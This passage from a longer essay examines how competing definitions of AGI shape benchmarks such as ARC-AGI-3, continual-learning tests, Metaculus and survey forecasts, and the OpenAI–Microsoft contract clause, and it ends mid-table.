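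It is fairer to compare a child with a model trained on the same number of words. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. The fourth competition keeps both limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries generally did better when their developers used more computing power, even with limited text. Models may therefore seem to need so much data partly because developers have found extra text cheaper than extra computation. But entrants compete largely on tests of grammar, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains, so a good result would not show that 100 million words are enough to produce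 a model that can pass a bar exam.

Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025) points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's vehicles had logged millions of hours and were still working up to driving on highways and in snow. Even 1 million hours is 10,000 times the teenager's 100.

Most of that gap comes from counting only the driving lessons. A 16-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 hours of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Counting all of those hours cuts the ratio of Waymo's 1 million hours to the teenager's from 10,000 to about 11. Waymo's software also needed fewer hours than the fleet logged, since a fleet goes on adding hours after it can drive. Still, the teenager spent hardly any of those 93,000 hours driving, so the comparison shows how much people can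 reuse from the rest of their lives when they learn something new.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, tests how well a system learns within a session. It is designed to hold priors and experience fixed, since nobody can measure them exactly. Each puzzle in the 2019 version shows about three examples of a coloured grid before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only the basic knowledge that some psychologists think people are born with, such as simple counting and geometry and the ideas that objects persist and agents pursue goals. Every puzzle is different, so memorising old ones should help little.

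AI systems did poorly on the puzzles for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its internal numbers while taking the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made progress by reasoning at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes each version as a response to weaknesses revealed by progress on the previous one.

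One of those weaknesses was the problem Chollet had set out to avoid. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers, deliberately or not, had made their models skilled at the earlier puzzles by training them on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. A new puzzle then resembles ones the model has already practised on. As evidence, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 named the correct colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. This strongly suggests that puzzles of this kind were in the training data. It is weaker evidence that Google trained on large numbers of invented puzzles, because the model could have learned the colours from the original puzzles, which had been public since 2019.

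ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, so the player must experiment to find out. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers kept most of the games private and deliberately made those different from the public ones.

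The score depends on how many actions a player uses. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the AI needs a, then

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the extra credit for using fewer actions than people. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels weigh more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels but needs twice as many actions on the last two scores 55% for the game, even though it finished. Another that matches people on four levels and never finishes the fifth scores 67%.

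The score counts only moves in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an AI can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Training text doesn't count either. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency as a measure of learning efficiency, but this measure covers only the experience a system needs inside one unfamiliar game.

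The human standard is less demanding than it may sound from the claim that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level comes from the middle of the range among people who completed it, so it excludes anyone who got stuck.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

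The harnesses differ in what the model can retain during a game. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the model's own notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The table shows Astra's results on the semi-private games at four levels of reasoning, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

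| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses the bottom row. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard one. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

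ARC Prize originally planned to report official scores without a harness, because a score achieved with one can reflect the intelligence of the harness's designer. In early tests, one specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The features that raised Astra's score are more general. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that retained reasoning and compaction also greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

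The right score depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is clearly better for ranking models from different companies, and ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately. The Provider Adapter harness may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game remembers why they made the last move without writing it down. ARC Prize believes, however, that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

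Some critics suspected that OpenAI had tuned its tests to get the highest score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, while the published figure was 99.9%. Those numbers match Astra's results at maximum and high effort. The effort setting hardly matters in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and the choice of harness matters far more.

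In that harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. In his 2019 paper, Chollet mentions that a definition could also include efficiency in computation and energy, but his formula leaves them out.

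ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI, although OpenAI's president suggested that it might be one. The foundation had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC-AGI-3's games are small, their rules never change, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They also have definite goals, which much of real life lacks. The foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and a few dozen games test only a small part of that range.

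The result does weaken one common argument. In August 2025, Second Thoughts suggested that examples in a prompt might only help a model recall ideas from its training, since models did badly on ARC-AGI puzzles. Astra worked out the rules of games designed to be unlike existing ones. If OpenAI did not train it on many similar games, this is good evidence that a model can need far more training data than a person and still learn some new things from less experience.

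### Is finished skill enough?

People who think only finished skill matters point out that a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Humans can't copy what they have learned into one another, so every new lawyer has to start from the beginning. If Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are divided among 150,000 copies, each copy's share is 100 million, about the number of words a child hears. A client who needs a contract has no obvious reason to care how much text went into the model that drafts it. Chollet himself accepts that testing skill is perfectly appropriate when all anyone wants from a system is the task exactly as specified.

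Training a model once and copying it many times only helps if the training data exists. Copying a model doesn't give it examples of a disease that doctors have seen six times, or of the filing system at a firm where it has never been used.

The same side argues that the comparison with a child ignores evolution, which gave humans a kind of pretraining over hundreds of millions of years. This is partly right, since babies do not start from nothing, but nobody inherits knowledge of law or chemistry, and evolution could pass on only a limited amount of information. Second Thoughts puts the human genome at a few billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. By comparison, 15 trillion tokens of text, at about four characters a token, would fill around 60,000 gigabytes. Chollet adds that evolution can record only what stays stable over very long periods, and that humans share most of their innate knowledge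 with other primates.

People probably do inherit a very good way of learning. Second Thoughts estimates that evolution has optimised hundreds of millions of decisions in the brain's design, and considers the methods for training AI crude by comparison. The evolutionary argument therefore explains why people need so few examples, but it gives an employer no reason to excuse a machine for needing thousands. The employer needs a worker who learns a new job quickly, wherever that ability came from.

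The case for requiring efficient learning is strongest for new and long tasks. Developers often train a model by having it attempt a task and adjusting it based on whether it succeeded. Second Thoughts estimates that each attempt provides roughly one bit of information. If a task takes a minute, a model can make 1,000 attempts in less than a day. If it takes a month, 1,000 attempts take 83 years in sequence, or a month if a thousand copies work at once. Copies can practise writing code this way, but a developer can't easily create a thousand real companies for them to manage.

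*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the reasoning models of early 2026 could automate work where they knew enough about the field and a program could check the answers exactly. People can reason about a subject they know little about, but in the paper's view a model's reasoning depends on training in that field. Companies can extend the models to new fields by paying for data and ways to check answers, but they will do this only where the work is valuable enough. Anyone who thinks a general system must handle work that nobody prepared it for will not count models extended this way as AGI, however many fields they cover.

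Defenders of finished skill can answer that copies of a model could also share what they learn on the job. If one copy spent a month as an apprentice accountant and another as a therapist, the developer could merge their learning into a model that does both. This would be a large advantage over people, but Second Thoughts argues that it probably would not work. Changes to the network that help with accounts may interfere with those that help with therapy. The accountant copy would also have learned confidential details about its clients, which the developer would have to remove before merging.

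### Learning that lasts

Astra's games test learning within a session, but an employee also has to remember mistakes from last month. In the ten-domain score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for storing new memories. Second Thoughts describes current models as doing everything "in their first hour on the job". It also reports that at GPT-5's launch, Altman linked AGI's arrival to continuous learning, the ability to gain new skills and knowledge while working.

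Developers can get part of the way by giving a model more text to read at the start of each session. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens at once, about as many words as a child hears in six weeks to four and a half months. At that length, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% of the computation per token, and 10% of the memory for earlier text, that its predecessor needed. Second Thoughts therefore now looks too pessimistic in considering the resources needed for such long contexts a fundamental barrier. Still, rereading text each session is not the same as having learned from it, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes long contexts as a foundation for exploring "online learning" in future.

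Measuring lasting learning is hard, because a model may do well on later tasks simply by being good at them from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tries to rule this out by giving each series of tasks its own hidden structure, which a model could not have learned in training. The model's results therefore improve only if it uses what happened earlier in the series. The tasks cover six areas, ranging from software engineering to forecasting epidemics. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to AI research. An agent carries out a series of machine-learning projects, each on a fixed budget, and the paper measures how the agent's earlier work affects where it starts, what it tries and how well it does.

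*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses professional assignments that more than 50 experts helped develop. Each assignment has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the assignments. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

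The low completion rate is less informative about learning than it seems. A system with a fixed 75% chance of passing each level it reached would, without learning anything, finish all five levels 24% of the time and clear about 46% of the levels. The best system's results are very close to this, but they don't rule out learning, since the later levels may be harder. The small gain from feedback is more direct evidence, but it comes from correcting one piece of work, which is easier than remembering the lesson for the next.

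A cleaner test would be to run the same agent through a series of tasks twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory erased after each task, and compare both runs with a new employee. Suppose the agent without memory handles 60% of a firm's requests correctly throughout, and the agent with memory improves from 60% to 62%. The employee starts at 40% and reaches 85% after three months. On the first day, the agent does better than the employee and would pass a test of finished skill. Results like these across many jobs would strongly support the view that AGI requires efficient learning.

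If, instead, agents without lasting memory matched experienced employees over months of ordinary work, that would show that most jobs require little that a well-trained model does not already know or cannot read in a file. The skill a model has after training would then be enough for a definition based on work. GDPval cannot show this, because its requests come with the necessary files and background. GPT-5 did worse when the requests left more for it to find out, which is modest evidence against this view.

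*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how to train models when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful, for example by using larger models or combining several. If such methods let a model reach the same skill from a thousandth of the text, training in rare languages and specialised fields would become much easier. But a model could learn everything it knows from 100 million words and still forget each conversation when it ends. Someone who wants AGI to learn like a person therefore has to say whether that means using as little training data, learning new tasks as quickly, or remembering them afterwards.

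## How do forecasts change with the definition?

A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2035 can't be judged right or wrong until someone decides what counts as AGI. Some forecasters write a checklist of tests and close the question when a system passes all of them. Others agree to ask a panel at a later date whether AGI exists. In most surveys of AI researchers, respondents estimate when machines will have an ability described in one sentence, with no procedure for checking their answers.

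The best-known checklists are on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users earn points for accurate predictions. Anthony (2020) posted the first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, in January 2020. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, has the same four tests but calls the target "AGI". The site has since renamed it "weakly general AI". In August 2020, Metaculus opened a harder question about "the first general AI system".

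The resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a question, also set who decides and which date counts. A public demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the system's developers settles the weaker question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The answer is the date when someone first described the system in public, even if the judges rule much later.

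### The four tests for "weakly general AI"

A typical college-educated person should find all four tests easy. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* relayed a post by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who said three of them had reportedly been met.

The first is a Turing test, in which judges question a hidden person and a hidden program and try to tell which is which. It has to be of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. Nobody ever won that medal, and Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, as "Ambiguous". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Mollick credits GPT-4.5 with passing an equivalent "weak" Turing test, but that may not be enough, since Metaculus' administrators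 have read the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges.

The second is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" is the suitcase. The system must score at least 90% on a robust version such as Winogrande, a large collection of such sentences. Mollick credits GPT-3 with passing, but the much stronger GPT-4 scored only 87.5% on Winogrande in OpenAI's technical report, so GPT-3 could have passed only on an easier version.

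The third is the mathematics section of the SAT. The system must reach the 75th percentile, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 89th percentile. Outsiders cannot check whether GPT-4 met the limit on exams, because OpenAI did not disclose the training data, but a model trained on much of the internet was probably trained on more than ten.

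The last test is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores an underground maze, collects keys and dies after most mistakes. The system must learn the game from the screen and standard controls and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play. Mollick listed this as the only test outstanding. Matuschak had already identified it as the main obstacle in 2023. He was fairly confident that a specially trained GPT-4 could pass the other three tests, but the model answered too slowly to play in real time.

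Montezuma's Revenge is therefore the only test that nobody in these sources says a model has passed outright, though the claims that models have passed the other three are loose. Lack of interest may explain part of the delay, since a company gains little by proving that its model can play a 40-year-old game.

### Is the limit on play a test of sample efficiency?

At 60 frames a second, the limit of 100 hours of play comes to 21.6 million frames. A common training budget in Atari research is 200 million frames, or about 926 hours, so the limit excludes systems that need that much practice. But Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit 200 times tighter, at 30 minutes. In November 2025, the median forecast for that question was 29 April 2026.

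But both limits apply only to hours of play, so in Chollet's terms they restrict experience but not priors. Maps and walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge have been online for decades, and a language model may know where the keys are before it starts playing.

Epoch AI measured learning from play more directly. It gave models the rulebook, card database and map of the card game Earthborne Rangers and had them play it 10 or 30 times. It encouraged them to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of the games would count. One game takes people two to four hours, so 30 games would take a person 60 to 120 hours, close to the limit for Montezuma's Revenge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 barely improved and stayed far below the expert score of 20 out of 21. Those models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which learned unfamiliar games quickly on ARC-AGI-3.

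A system can also fail the criterion for reasons unrelated to learning. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes tests of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. The tester concluded that Operator met the criterion's original intention but struggled with the exact challenge because of odd visual weaknesses. Forecasts need to be scored on the exact challenge, because it would be unfair to score them on someone's sense of the original intention. The question may therefore stay open because a model has poor vision.

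### What the "unified" clause excludes

Both questions require a single unified system. A chatbot joined to a separate program for Montezuma's Revenge would not qualify, even if the pair passed every test. Metaculus suggests that a unified system should be able to explain its reasoning on a maths problem, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the game.

Mollick's count doesn't meet the requirement that a single system pass every test, because he credits three different models with the three tests. A later model could probably pass all three, but somebody has to show it. One trader on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave the single-system requirement and Montezuma's Revenge as the reasons for betting against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

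The clause is less clear about tools. A language model might write a small program during the game to press the buttons. The judges might accept this because the model could explain what the program does, but they could also call the program a specialised part.

### The tests for "the first general AI system"

For the harder question, it is enough that some people can complete each test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies the criteria:

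- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions meant to favour the human participants.
- Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields, with no field below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with its first answer to each.

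The question set is the 57-subject one on which GPT-4 averaged 86.4%, so a model was already close to meeting one half of that criterion in 2023. The model car task is the only physical one on either list, and a language model could meet the other three criteria years before a robot had the dexterity for it.

Requiring an AI to pass every test also pushes the date back. If each of four tests had an 80% chance of being passed by 2030, and the chances were independent, there would be only a 41% chance of all four being passed by then. Metaculus forecasts show the same effect. In August 2025, the median was March 2029 for *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) and July 2032 for the whole checklist in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

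People disagree about whether the harder checklist is too hard or too easy. Matuschak thinks it describes a weak superintelligence. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself could pass. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though only a handful of people had traded. Both views are reasonable, because the list demands more breadth than almost any person has but doesn't test lasting learning.

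### Where the two questions stand

On 26 October 2026, both Metaculus questions were still open. For weakly general AI, the median forecast was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the first general AI system, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The early end of the first range, 23 September 2026, had already passed. This may be because forecasters put a quarter of the probability on existing systems, since the judges may settle on a past date, or because some users had not updated their predictions.

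The medians have moved a good deal even though the tests have not changed. The median for the harder question was April 2030 in Metaculus' figures of February 2025, June 2033 that October, and November 2030 a year later. The median for the weaker question was 18 October 2025 when a user opened the Manifold market on weak AGI, and October 2027 by late October 2025.

The site's medians fit together poorly. On a third question, forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after the first weak AGI. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general system. Individual forecasters do not necessarily hold this odd combination of views, because medians do not strictly add up and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence.

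### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the last round, with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey describes human-level AI in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
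- Full automation of labour is possible when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later.

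*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by staff, attributes the later date to full automation also requiring economic deployment. The definition of full automation does not support this, since it concerns only whether machines could be built. A more likely explanation is that "task" makes people think of something short and separate, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a judge, with all the responsibility and trust that the job involves.

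The form of the question mattered as well. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers, which in calendar years come to:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Median year for a 50% chance | 2043 | 2093 |
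| Median chance by a given year | 50% by 2063 | 10% by 2073 |

For "every task", the same 50% chance falls in 2043 or 2063, depending on which half answered.

Adamczewski found that people report the "every task" result far more often than the other, so researchers as a group seem to expect human-level AI sooner than their full answers imply. He combined both wordings into one estimate, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date also depends on his using the median respondent instead of averaging everyone's probabilities, and he has very little confidence that this is the better method.

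Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026. Its forecast of 2047 for every task reflects what researchers thought some months after GPT-4 came out.

### A panel that will vote on AGI

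The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must:

- outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at the standard of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation
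- cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour.

Fixing the human standard at 2025 stops the threshold from rising as professionals start to use better AI. The cost limit is loose, because a system could pass at a price that no ordinary employer would pay, even before adding the cost of checking its work.

The panel estimated the chance that more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, rather than predicting the arrival of such a system directly. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put this chance at 80%. If it does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

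The condition makes the dates earlier. A conditional 50% by 2050 is 40% overall, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the experts' conditional 75% by 2065 is 60% overall. On a straight line between those points, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate, since it combines medians that may come from different people, but it is a fairer date than 2050 to compare with a forecast that lacks the condition.

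### Milestones in place of AGI

Todd would prefer people to drop the word AGI and name the ability they mean. His main example is AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which forecasts a series of milestones on the way to AI that improves itself:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | could replace an AGI project's entire software engineering staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | fully automates AI research and development |
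| Superintelligent AI researcher | exceeds the project's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median one |
| TED-AI | matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first milestone would be the easiest to test, because a company could take its engineers off coding and see whether the work slowed down. For the automation of research, Todd suggests a different test, which is whether progress would slow more if the company stopped using AI than if it dismissed its human researchers. This is a lower threshold than full automation, since the researchers could still be contributing a good deal. He puts the chance of AI being able to automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%.

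The definitions based on gaps in ability need an agreed scale for measuring it, and none exists. If the median researcher scored 100 for research ability and the best scored 130, a superintelligent researcher would need 190. Without such a scale, two observers could watch the same system and disagree about whether it had met the definition.

Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI" means AI capable of changing society and the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition is meant for people who care about AI's consequences, and it can apply to a system that is superb at science but useless at most jobs. Todd objects that it gives no indication of which abilities would have such an effect. It is also hard to tell whether a system meets the definition. Several years of economic growth well above the usual rate would be good evidence, but it would come late, and a system capable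 of such change might not show up in the statistics if its owner hardly used it.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is the best-known forecast of transformative AI. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using five guesses based partly on the human brain, and then estimated how soon developers could afford that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her forecast for transformative AI centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

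In January 2026 Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose a different target, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The target matters to her research on whether AI could take over the world because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves.

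Nobody can run the experiment, so observers would have to judge whether robots under AI control can do each step without human help, from mining the quartz and making the chips to building the data centres and repairing the power grid. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still do scattered jobs and nobody knows whether the systems could replace them. The target also depends on companies deploying AI throughout the industry. She sees this as an advantage, because she expects them to do so within a couple of years of its becoming possible, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. She thinks an AI population that can sustain itself in this way might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

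### How much of the spread is wording?

| Definition | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | October 2026 | 2027 |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Metaculus users | August 2025 | 2029 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users | October 2026 | 2030 |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Cotra | January 2026 | 2036 or earlier |
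| Transformative AI | Cotra | 2022 | 2040 |
| Better than top professionals at non-physical work | Superforecasters on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| The same | Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 |

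The effect of wording is clearest when one group answers several questions. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, but AGI only in 2050. The same people answered both questions in the same weeks, so neither optimism nor the survey date can explain the 20-year gap. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for every task and every occupation also comes from a single survey, in which the two wordings hardly differ in meaning.

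Forecasts differ widely even when people answer the same question. Among the researchers whom AI Impacts asked for a year, Adamczewski's figures for "every task" run from 2030 at the 15th percentile to 2073 at the 85th, a gap of 43 years. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different dates.

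Cotra's forecast is for self-sufficient AI, which would have to run mines and chip factories. That is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, yet her date is more than a decade earlier than the panel's date for office work alone. The difference in definitions can't explain her earlier date, which comes from expecting much faster progress.

It is harder to tell how much of the 20-year gap between the second Metaculus forecast and that of the institute's experts comes from the definitions. Only the Metaculus question requires a robot, but it tests just a few skills, while the institute requires excellence in every office occupation. The forecasters also differ, since Metaculus users choose to take part and the institute recruits its experts. Separating these causes would require asking both groups to forecast under both definitions at the same time.

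There is some evidence that the panel's experts underestimate AI progress. They predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But these are software tasks, on which AI has improved unusually fast, so even if the forecast proves too low, that would be weak evidence about the other occupations in the definition.

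### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) declared that GPT-6 Astra met the definition of AGI that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. Forrester refused to extend that definition and accused the rest of the industry of having extended theirs for years. The AI researcher Toby Walsh disagreed in Information Age (2026), arguing that ARC-AGI-3, which Astra had almost completed, covers only one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

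The complaint about moving goalposts is strongest when a system meets a criterion and the world stays much the same. People expect AGI to have large effects. A few dozen forecasters on Metaculus predict that five years after AGI, the world economy will grow 7.4% a year and 39.7% of Americans will be in work, compared with about 60% in recent years. If a system passed the agreed tests and no such effects followed, only some of the possible reasons would justify a new definition.

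If a system meets a criterion for AGI and the expected effects don't follow, the criterion may have been a poor measure of the ability people cared about. Suppose a system passes every law exam but fails when a firm gives it a real client's file. The exam measured less than its supporters thought, so replacing it is a correction. Alternatively, the system may handle the file well while the firm's insurer forbids its use. In that case the system has the ability and only the effects are delayed, so a critic who responds by raising the threshold is mistaking slow adoption for a lack of skill. Firms may also use the system everywhere while economic growth hardly changes. Then the forecast of the effects was wrong, and the definition can stand.

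Transformative AI is an exception, because its definition consists of effects. If they never come, even with wide use, the system did not qualify.

Changing the definition looks like evasion when critics accepted a test in advance, reject it only after a system passes, and cannot name anything important that the system still fails to do. Metaculus made a fairer change by giving its 2020 checklist a more modest name, keeping the tests, and putting the stricter ones in a separate question. People who had forecast on the old tests could still find out whether they were right.

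The definition of AGI can also become less demanding. Cotra writes that the term "practically begs to be watered down", and Todd worries that if people apply it to today's systems, the public may see that life has not changed much and conclude that AGI was never a big deal, just before far more capable systems arrive. A company that has promised investors AGI has a reason to prefer a lower threshold, and a sceptic with a reputation to protect has a reason to prefer a higher one.

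Correcting a definition, even for good reason, does not make an old failed prediction right. Someone who said that no machine would ever pass a bar exam was wrong about the exam, whatever it turned out to measure.

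## What happens when a contract or a law depends on the definition?

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract under which Microsoft would have lost some of its most valuable rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and in 2020 signed an agreement that gave it exclusive rights to OpenAI's models. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said this licence would expire once it achieved AGI.

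OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) describes this as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The public definition left OpenAI a lot of discretion. Under its charter, an AGI must "outperform" people at most economically valuable work, but Fortune's summary of the definition covers only cognitive tasks and requires only that the system match people. A system that matched office workers but could not do physical work might meet Fortune's wording, but it would fail the charter's if physical work counts. OpenAI could also delay a declaration, and may well have preferred to while it needed Microsoft's money and computers.

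### A test in dollars

In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more specific test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. That was reportedly about the most that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. The test protected Microsoft because OpenAI could not end the licence until it had systems that could repay those investors.

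Because profit also depends on spending, a company could move the date without changing its model. Suppose it earns $150 billion a year from one model. If it spends $140 billion a year, mostly on training the next model, its profit is $10 billion a year, and it needs ten years to accumulate $100 billion. If it stops training new models and spends only $50 billion a year, it reaches $100 billion in one year with the same model. A company could also delay the date by lowering its prices or spending more on research. Because the reported test concerned what the systems could earn, the parties might have disagreed over a sales forecast.

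### The expert panel and the end of the clause

OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025 that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). It announced new terms on 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
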